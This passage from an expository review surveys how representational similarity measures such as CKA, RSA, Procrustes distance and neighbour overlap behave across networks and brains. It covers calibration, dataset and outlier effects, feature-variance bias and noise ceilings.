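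| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed most of the trend for the measures that use all distances or inner products, though a correlation of 0.45 remained. It made almost no difference for neighbour overlap. If two networks are unrelated, their average overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, regardless of the networks' width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01.

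All 204 pairs remained significantly similar on both kinds of measure, so image and language networks do share some overall structure. But the evidence that they share more of it as they get larger is weak.

Gröger and colleagues also tried CKA with a very narrow kernel, which depends on the exact distances between close neighbours. Raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were near 0. The same inputs were neighbours across networks, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Tests with video networks showed the same pattern.

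### Shared links and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on the distances between them. CKA is global and depends on numerical values, so either difference could explain the contrast between the two measures.

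To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they compared the networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of links that appear in both trees. After calibration, all 204 pairs were also significantly similar on this measure, and similarity generally rose with model size. They concluded that networks also converge globally on which inputs are related.

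The spanning tree may not capture enough global structure to support this conclusion. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. Across the 204 pairs, the tree score and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968, as one would expect if they measured much the same thing. Comparing only the longer links would be a stronger test.

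The second part of the study is more convincing. You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and links, but gave each shared one a weight that fell as the two networks' distances diverged:

weight = exp(−|log(distance in X) − log(distance in Y)|/τ).

Here τ sets the tolerance. Each network's distances are first divided by a typical large distance in that network. If two distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

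| Tolerance τ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule can only lower the weights, so some decline was inevitable. More importantly, the rise with model size also flattened for both scores. This supports the earlier result that networks are much more similar in which inputs they group together than in how far apart they place them.

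### The choice of dataset

A similarity score compares two networks on one set of inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how consistent these scores are across datasets. They computed CKA between all pairs of 64 image networks on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. The average correlation was 0.756, which squares to 0.57, so one dataset's scores typically account for a little over half of the variation in another's.

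How consistent the scores were across datasets depended mainly on how the networks had been trained, and little on their architecture. The scores were most consistent when both networks had learned from images without labels, and least consistent when one had been trained on labelled images and the other on images with text. Medical images and photographs of aircraft gave scores that agreed poorly with those from almost every other dataset.

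The dataset also affected the link between similarity and performance. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, networks with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate networks had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues concluded that whether the Platonic hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

One reason for such differences is that a few large groups of inputs can dominate the score. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cats and trucks. Two networks have 100 units each, and in both, one unit averages 5 for cats and −5 for trucks. All other variation is independent noise with a variance of 1. With many inputs, linear CKA is

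25²/(26² + 99) = 0.81,

although the networks agree on nothing except whether the picture shows a cat or a truck. Among cats alone, the score would be 0.

Ordinary calibration would leave this 0.81 almost unchanged, because it shuffles images across classes, pairing cats with trucks, and so the shuffled scores are low. If the researcher shuffles only within each class, the shuffled scores are also about 0.81, and the calibrated score drops to roughly zero. Shuffling within classes therefore tests whether two networks share anything beyond the classes.

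### Outliers

A single unusual input, such as a corrupted image, can have the same effect. Take two networks with one unit each, 1,000 inputs, and activations that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. With one unit per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation, which is close to 0. Now suppose one more input produces an activation of 100 in both. The score becomes about

[100²/(1,000 + 100²)]² = 0.83.

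Shuffling doesn't reveal when a high score depends on a single outlier. Only about one random shuffle in a thousand pairs the outlier with itself, so the threshold stays low and the calibrated score stays high. The high score is correct in the sense that the pairing matters, but it matters for only one input.

The outlier barely affects measures based on ranks. It is involved in only 0.2 per cent of all pairs of inputs, so RSA with a rank correlation would rise by less than 0.01. A simple check is to remove the few inputs with the longest activation vectors and recompute the score.

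### Recording too few units

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, showed that recording only a small sample lowers both CKA and CCA. With few neurons, the principal components of the recording point in different directions from those of the whole population, and the difference is largest for the weaker components.

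For CKA, the size of the effect is easy to estimate. Kang and colleagues treat the recorded neurons as random mixtures of the whole population's activity. On average, the table of inner products from such a sample is correct, but its random errors make the table longer as a vector, and CKA divides by that length. If N is the number of recorded neurons and D the effective number of dimensions in the population's responses, the score is about

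√(N/(N + D + 1))

times its true value. With D = 20, the factor is 0.70 for 20 neurons, 0.91 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000.

This is compatible with the earlier result that wide networks get inflated scores, because the two results use different reference points. Having few inputs raises CKA above the value it would have with unlimited inputs, while recording few neurons lowers it below the value the whole population would give on the same inputs. A brain study can have both biases at once.

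The factor is the same for every network that researchers compare with the same recording, so on average it doesn't change which network has the highest CKA. CCA rankings are less reliable. In a simulation with 200 inputs and 30 neurons, Kang and colleagues built one model that matched the brain's three strongest components and another that matched the next three. The second model's true similarity to the brain was higher, as measured by a version of CCA limited to the top ten components, but the first scored higher in the sample because the weaker components were harder to recover.

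Their remedy estimates the score for the whole population by assuming that the variances of the components fall off in a regular way (a power law). In simulations with identical representations, it recovered a score close to 1 from about 20 neurons. On recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, it gave higher similarities than the raw scores. The theory predicts this, but the true values are unknown, and the estimate depends on the assumed power law.

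Measurement noise also lowers similarity scores. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla compared people's brain scans with each other and with artificial networks. Only the scans contained measurement noise, so it lowered the scores between people more. In some regions with unreliable recordings, networks therefore appeared closer to a person's brain than other people's brains did, but these scores don't show that the networks really were closer.

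### How often the measures agree

Despite these problems, different similarity measures often give similar results. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used brain scans of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes to measure how similar the representations in each of 180 brain regions were across people. Across the regions, scores from debiased CKA and RSA correlated at 0.91, and scores from two versions of RSA, one using ranks and the other using the distances themselves, correlated at 0.99. The same three groups of regions stood out with every measure.

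However, CKA gave higher scores than RSA did to a region on the side of the brain that responds to people and animals, and lower scores to early visual areas. The researchers attribute this to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant components, which are often stronger in higher-level regions. Either measure would have led to the same conclusion about where in the brain people's representations agree, but the choice of measure might have changed how these two areas ranked against each other.

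### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers have also built tests in which they know roughly what the answer should be, because measures can agree and still be wrong. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, started by requiring that a measure be sensitive to changes that matter, such as the loss of information that a probe needs, and insensitive to changes that don't, such as a different random start to training.

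The first test compared BERT models trained from different random weights. Projection-weighted CCA failed because it gave the seventh layers of two models a lower similarity score than it gave the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better and could distinguish the seventh layer of another model from the fourth or tenth layer of the same one.

The second test was to delete principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and train a sentiment probe on the rest. A deletion counted as detected once it changed the similarity score more than retraining from a different random start did.

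| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacted last because it weights each component by its variance, and the deleted components had little. It was working as designed, since it measures how most of a layer's activity is arranged. But a researcher who took a high CKA to mean that two layers carry the same information would have missed most of the probe's fall in accuracy towards 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

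Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into a benchmark with 30,480 examples. For each set of networks, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and checked whether the others' accuracy fell as their measured distance from it grew. They used either the accuracy of a probe or the network's accuracy on unfamiliar data. Procrustes distance, a classical measure that researchers had often overlooked, did consistently well, but on one set of networks no measure did significantly better than chance.

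Despite that result, Procrustes distance shouldn't be the default for every comparison. Gröger and colleagues found that its score also depends on width when there are few inputs, so it needs calibration as much as CKA does.

In 2025, Klabunde and colleagues published a larger benchmark, ReSi, which covers networks for language, images and graphs. Some of its tests use groups of networks that differ in a known way, for example because some groups were trained on partly random labels. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. No measure did best across all the tests and kinds of network, so a high rank on image networks is little reason to trust a measure on language models.

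## What strong features hide, and what similarity says about function

Calibration removes the part of a similarity score that is due to chance. The calibrated score still depends mostly on the features that produce the largest differences in the activations, though a network may rely just as much on features that produce small differences. Lampinen and colleagues studied this by training networks to compute several features equally well and then measuring how much of the activity each feature accounted for.

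### One easy feature and one hard feature

The basic experiment used the same small networks from which a probe could decode the easy feature even before training. The easy feature is a single input bit, and the hard one is the parity of four other bits (whether their sum is odd). The trained networks compute both features perfectly, and each output is a linear function of the 64 units in the last hidden layer.

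To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, the researchers used regression in the opposite direction from a probe. They predicted every unit's activation from the feature's value. The share of all variation in the activations that this regression predicts is the variance explained. For a yes-or-no feature whose two values are equally common, it is

variance explained = ¼‖Δ‖² / total variance,

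where Δ is the difference in means, because each class mean lies half of Δ away from the overall mean.

In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the parity feature about 5 per cent. By the formula, the difference in means for the easy feature is roughly √10, or 3.2, times as long as the one for parity. One of the networks' two outputs depends only on parity, so a researcher who used variance to measure importance would wrongly conclude that parity hardly matters to these networks.

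Single units showed the same gap. Most responded to the easy feature, and even the units with the most information about parity, the hard feature, tended to vary more with the easy one. Learning parity also made the easy feature stronger. The variance it explained kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on parity was rising fastest.

### Why the easy feature dominates

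One possible cause is that networks learn the easy feature first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on parity alone until they learned it, then added the easy feature. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance, so learning order is only part of the cause.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why simple features are learned first. It treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data that the rule fails to predict. With little data, a simple rule gives the shorter total. A complex rule does so only when there is enough data for its better predictions to save more length than the rule itself adds. This theory concerns features that compete to predict the same label. In the parity experiment each feature had its own output, so the theory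 may help explain the order of learning but not why the gap persisted afterwards.

Researchers also disagree about what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several definitions, including that a feature is simple if smaller networks can learn it, or if a linear probe can decode it most easily before training. Parity is harder than a single bit by several standards, since it needs a larger network, more training steps and more data.

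The other cause is that there are more ways to represent a nonlinear feature. The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it in at least two ways:

| Input bits | Network 1: "at least one", "both" | Network 2: "only the first", "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
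| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In network 1, the first unit minus the second gives XOR, and in network 2, the sum of the two units does. Although both networks compute only XOR, its value explains just a third of the variance in each network's activations, and the rest comes from intermediate steps. No transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's, because network 1 gives the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while network 2 gives the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). By contrast, all the natural ways of representing a single input bit are the same up to a linear transformation.

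Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured how much variance all 16 patterns of the four parity bits explained together, which counts any intermediate step that depends only on those bits. When the networks had learned both features at once, the gap remained large. When they had learned parity first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one. The two causes together explain the gap in these small networks.

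Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variance than equally hard ones present in 50 per cent. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a feature present in a share p of examples contributes p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² to the variance. That is 0.09‖Δ‖² for the rare feature and 0.25‖Δ‖² for the common one, so the rare feature would explain about a third as much even if its Δ were the same length.

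### How general the bias is

In networks of the basic type, the gap grew with depth but changed little with width. Without dropout, the gap appeared with every training algorithm the researchers tried. With moderate dropout, Adam and several other common algorithms produced a slight bias towards the hard feature, but only at the very end of training.

In other kinds of network, some features still explained much more variance than others, but the simplest feature did not always explain the most. The transformers in these experiments had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time.

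| Network and task | Layer | Features that explained the most variance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, letter sequences | Last decoder layer | Simple features, and those reported early in the output |
| Transformer, nested brackets | Last encoder layer | Maximum depth of nesting |
| Transformer, nested brackets | Last decoder layer | Type of the first bracket, the simplest feature |
| Transformer, English sentences | Last encoder layer | Sentence structure |
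| Transformer, English sentences | Last decoder layer | Which nouns filled which roles |
| Image network without residual connections | Final pooling layer | Colour |
| ResNet, one object per picture | Final pooling layer | Shape |
| ResNet, three objects per picture | Final pooling layer | Colour and texture |

The clearest reversal was in the ResNets. They learned colour first, and shape was the hardest feature for them to learn, but shape explained the most variance when each picture had one object. One suggested reason is that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, favour features that depend on a large area of the picture. In the sentences, a noun's identity was probably strong because it had many possible values, while features such as singular or plural had only two.

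These were all small networks trained on artificial data. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues that found compatible patterns in larger networks trained on ImageNet, though with less control over the features. Some features are probably much stronger than others in most trained networks, but it would be rash to assume without checking that the strong ones are the simple ones.

### Principal components and other summaries

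Because the easy feature has the most variance, it fills the first principal components. A plot of the first two components of the basic network showed two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy bit, and no visible effect of parity. Each additional easy feature a network had to learn moved parity one component later. With four easy features, parity appeared only in the sixth component.

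The missing components affect the output. In one network, when the researchers kept only the top two components, accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on parity, and parity didn't improve until they kept at least four. The plotting method t-SNE, which focuses on near neighbours, showed parity more clearly when there was one easy feature but not when there were four.

Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness. They are trained to minimise the squared error in reconstructing activations, so missing a weak feature adds little to the error. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) states that its method assumes a feature's magnitude reflects its importance, and that this assumption fails if the autoencoder preserves irrelevant details but misses something essential to the computation.

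Even a nearly perfect reconstruction may leave most of the activity unexplained. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a sparse autoencoder that reproduced 99.7 per cent of the variance in a language model's activations. The fifteen features that the study interpreted as carrying information about names explained 30.7 per cent, and hundreds of uninterpreted features explained the rest. A feature's share of the variance can overstate or understate its importance, so these figures don't measure how much the fifteen features matter.

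### Similarity scores between networks

A simple calculation shows what the bias does to similarity scores. Suppose a network that does both tasks represents the easy feature with variance 10 and parity with variance 1, about the ratio in the experiment, and ignore all other activity. Its linear CKA with a network that represents only the easy feature is

10/√(10² + 1²) = 0.995.

The network that does both tasks has a similarity of 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 with a network that represents only parity. By this measure, it looks almost identical to a network that cannot do the hard task.

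RSA showed the same pattern in a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to each other. When networks had to compute several features, some trained on hard features looked more like networks that computed easy features of the same inputs than like others trained on the same hard tasks. Using cosine distances or rank correlations didn't remove the effect.

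The XOR networks show how this can happen. The two inputs that network 1 represents identically are the furthest apart in network 2, and vice versa, so RSA with a rank correlation gives −1, the lowest possible score. A linear readout cannot compute XOR from a third network that only copies the two input bits.

| Pair of networks | RSA (rank correlation) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 and network 2 | −1 | 0.20 |
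| Copying network and network 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Copying network and network 2 | 0 | 0.63 |

By both measures, the copying network is closer to each of the others than they are to each other.

### Probes and unlabelled features

Linear probes mostly avoid this problem. The network's output is a linear readout of the last hidden layer, so a probe trained on parity labels can find parity there even if parity explains little of the variance, and so can a difference in means. But a researcher has to think of parity first and label the inputs for it. Researchers who don't know what a network computes usually start with principal components, clusters or the inputs that activate a unit most, and these methods show the strong features first. Lampinen and colleagues compare the result to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

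Interventions don't remove this bias by themselves, because researchers usually use such analyses to choose what to intervene on. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide another's contribution, making the first look like the only cause of the behaviour. Giving every direction equal weight doesn't solve the problem either, because in the basic network the two outputs can depend on at most two of the 64 dimensions. Equal weighting would therefore mostly amplify activity that has no effect on the output.

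### Computing on encrypted data

In all these experiments, a linear readout could recover the hard feature. But a system can compute with information that no simple readout can find. For example, homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry made fully general in 2009, lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simplified version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 needs only whole numbers. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, one picks a small random number r and a large random number q and computes

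c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt c, one divides it by p and checks whether the remainder is odd. Let p be 101. With r = 3 and q = 7, the bit 1 becomes 714. With r = 2 and q = 12, the bit 0 becomes 1,216. The sum of these ciphertexts is 1,930, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. Since 11 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1, the XOR of the two bits. The product of the ciphertexts is 868,224, which leaves a remainder of 28 and decrypts to 0, the AND of the two bits.

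Adding four encrypted bits in this way gives their encrypted parity. A computer can therefore calculate the hard feature from the earlier experiment, and someone without the key could not learn any of the bits from the intermediate numbers. (Real schemes use far larger numbers and keep the remainders from growing too large.) A linear probe on the encrypted numbers would detect nothing, and each new choice of r and q would give different numbers for the same bits.

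Lampinen and colleagues use this example to show that a system can use a feature without representing it in a straightforward format that researchers can easily decode. They don't suggest that brains or trained networks encrypt their activity. Encrypted computation is too slow for many practical uses, and they think similar practical limits may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

### Same function, different representations

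Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how far representation and function can separate in a simple kind of network. It has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinear function. The hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because

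W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

The hidden activations, however, change from h to Qh, and unless Q is a rotation, the distances between different inputs' activations can change too. The network can also carry input information that doesn't affect the output, if the second layer cancels or ignores it. This allows almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this by finding weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items while the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant.

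They obtained a similar result with a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They rearranged its activations for 1,024 pictures into an image of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training picture.

Conversely, two networks with the same hidden activations can produce different outputs if their second layers differ. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, the result depended more on which type of solution each network used than on whether the two computed the same function. Networks that carried a lot of irrelevant information predicted others well because they contained more information to predict from.

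The same freedom can make a probe go out of date. Braun and colleagues randomly varied a network's weights among solutions with identical outputs, and a linear decoder trained at the start soon stopped working. Researchers who continue training a network should therefore retest their old probes, even if the network's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Why robustness to noise can restore the link

If representations are this unconstrained, it is puzzling that separately trained networks so often have similar ones. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights favours particular solutions, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input don't.

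The smallest possible network shows why. Suppose one hidden unit passes on an input x, which is either 1 or −1, and the output should equal x. The two weights then have to satisfy w₁w₂ = 1. Noise in the input with variance σ² causes an average squared error of

(w₁w₂)²σ² = σ²,

whichever weights the network uses. If each weight has independent noise with variance σ² instead, the average squared error is

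(w₁² + w₂²)σ² + σ⁴.

The first term is 2σ² when both weights equal 1, and about 100σ² when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Noise in the weights therefore favours the balanced solution, which fixes the size of the hidden activation.

For larger networks, Braun and colleagues proved that, given suitable noise levels in the two layers, the solutions most robust to weight noise have the smallest sum of squared hidden activations and squared second-layer weights. In these solutions, the task and the training data determine the hidden activations up to a rotation. Rotations don't affect CKA or RSA with Euclidean distances, so the scores reflect the task rather than an arbitrary choice of weights.

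Training may favour such solutions, because small initial weights and penalties on large weights both tend to keep the weights small. This would explain why similarity scores are often informative, but training doesn't guarantee such solutions. The theory also covers only linear networks, which cannot compute parity, so it doesn't show that robust nonlinear networks would give easy and hard features equal variance.

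### Same geometry, differently organised units

Two networks can also arrange the inputs in the same way while their individual units respond differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) produced this difference deliberately in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained image networks on MNIST with an additional objective that pulled units with the same preferred digit towards the same pattern of responses. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent, but the units came to respond to particular digits instead of responding to several in a graded way.

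To compare how the units are organised, they treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to all the inputs, which means comparing columns of the data matrix X rather than rows. The table gives the average similarity to ordinary networks, with 20 training runs of each kind.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
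| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The specialised networks were as similar to ordinary networks as ordinary networks were to one another on all three standard measures. Yet the specialised networks relied on more separate pathways for each digit and were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred pictures, at 28 per cent compared with 32 per cent for ordinary networks. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a random 5 per cent of the neurons had close to the maximum similarity to the full population, as measured by RSA and CKA.

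RSA and CKA are designed to ignore how activity is spread over units, which makes this result less surprising. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that their results invalidate these measures, or that their own measure identifies the causes of behaviour. Their experiment adds an example in which a difference in how activity was spread over units accompanied a small difference in behaviour on unusual inputs. A researcher who wants to know whether two networks use the same internal mechanism needs to compare the units as well.

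### Similarity as usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that the link between representation and function is reliable in one direction. They start from the information that a limited reader, such as a linear probe, can extract. If V is the set of allowed readers, the usable information about a task Y in the activations Z is

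I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | Z),

where each H_V is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve. Two networks are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about it to what the other already provides. They are representationally similar if this holds for the input itself, so that each network's activations can be reconstructed from the other's.

If two networks contain the same information about their input, they also contain the same information about any task whose answer the input determines. The reverse doesn't hold for a single task, because two networks can both keep what the task needs and discard different irrelevant details. Likewise, similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on a coarser version of it. In an experiment with 100 kinds of object, networks were almost always at least as similar on 20 broader classes as on the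 original 100 kinds.

To test the theory, they made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks. They measured functional similarity by stitching, in which a learned map feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another. As the measure of reconstruction approached 1, the probability that the stitched network kept more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy also approached 1. Stitching also worked well for many pairs with low representational similarity. It often succeeded in only one direction, so it has to be tested in both.

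This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, who found similar representations without similar functions, but the two papers define function differently. Braun and colleagues mean what the network outputs, which also depends on its later layers, while Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable reader could obtain from the activations. Two identical layers followed by different outputs therefore differ in function by the first definition but not by the second.

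The guarantee also requires a perfect or nearly perfect match. In the earlier example, the network with only the easy feature has a CKA of 0.995 with the network that has both. The first network can reconstruct 10/11, or 91 per cent, of the second's variance, but parity is entirely in the remaining 9 per cent. A high score below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that two networks can do the same tasks. The experiments also compared only image networks of the same general type, so it is unclear how well the results apply to language models.

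### How much understanding survives

Strongly represented features may be strong for a reason, and studying them may still teach researchers something about the network. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues support this. When they added and subtracted the difference in means for the easy feature, the network's answer about that feature flipped on every input, and none of its answers about parity changed. Doing the same with the difference in means for parity flipped every answer about parity and none about the easy feature. This took a smaller change, as one would expect if the class means for parity are closer together.

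Strong features also influence what a network learns next. The researchers trained new classifiers on the hidden activations, using labels that the easy feature and parity predicted equally well. They tested the classifiers on inputs where the two features disagreed. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both had been weak predictors, but mostly on the easy one when both had been strong predictors. The variance a feature explains can therefore help predict how a network will generalise after further training.

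The high CKA between the network that does both tasks and the one that does only the easy task reflects a computation they share, but it doesn't show that they compute all the same things. For the same reason, finding a strong feature and confirming its effect with an intervention gives good evidence about that feature but little evidence about what else the network uses.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest starting from behaviour instead. If the features found so far are the whole explanation, a network that keeps only those features should still do everything the original does. In the basic experiment, a network reduced to its top two components would fail on parity, showing that something was missing. This test depends on how thoroughly researchers can list and check a network's behaviour, which is easy with two outputs but very hard with a language model.

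### Agreement between brains as a ceiling

The same problem affects how neuroscientists judge models of the brain. They often test a network by using a linear readout of its activations to predict brain recordings. Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. Researchers therefore divide the network's score by an estimate of the best possible score, called the noise ceiling. When each person has seen the stimuli only once, researchers often estimate the ceiling from how well other people's responses predict that person's.

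This treats whatever people don't share as noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people might compute the same feature in incompatible ways, like the two XOR networks. If those networks were two brains, the ceiling measured with linear CKA would be 0.20, and the model that only copies the inputs would score 0.63, well above it. They also cite a study of language comprehension by Tuckute and colleagues, in which people shared a few important dimensions of brain activity, but these accounted for less than half of the explainable variance within each person.

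Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, worked out the size of a related error. In their model, the stimulus produces a set of underlying signals, and each recorded location in each brain contains its own mixture of them plus noise. The true ceiling for one person's recording is

√[signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)].

Correlating one person's recording with the average of many other people's gives the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that person's mixture and the average one. If signal and noise have equal variance, the true ceiling is 0.71, and with a cosine of 0.8 the estimate is 0.57. A model with a raw correlation of 0.5 would then seem to reach 88 per cent of the ceiling when it reaches 71 per cent.

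Adding more subjects doesn't fix this, because the cosine stays below 1 as long as people's mixtures differ. Maier and colleagues recommend treating ceilings estimated across subjects as lower bounds and reporting a range, which in this example would run from 0.5 (the uncorrected score) to 0.88. Repeated recordings of the same person give a better estimate if that person's responses don't change much between sessions.

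In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view and propose agreement between brains as the standard for models. A model would pass if, after correction for noise, it differed from brains no more than brains differ from one another. On some common tests of vision, models have reached about 90 per cent of the agreement between animals, but they remain far below it in part of the frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers need new tests more than small improvements on the old ones.

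There is a good case for judging a model against the similarity between brains if the question is whether the model resembles a brain as closely as another brain does. Agreement between people is substantial. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* combined several similarity measures and found that responses from the same cortical area formed tight groups across subjects. But a model can pass this test by matching only the features that people represent in the same way. With recordings from only a few animals, it might also pass because the test is too weak to detect a difference.

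Researchers should therefore report agreement between subjects as a reference point, alongside a ceiling from repeated recordings of the same subject. But even this better ceiling only concerns how much variance a model explains. A model that captured everything in the last hidden layer of the basic network except parity would still explain about 95 per cent of that layer's variance, so a researcher would have to test for parity directly to find out whether it was missing.
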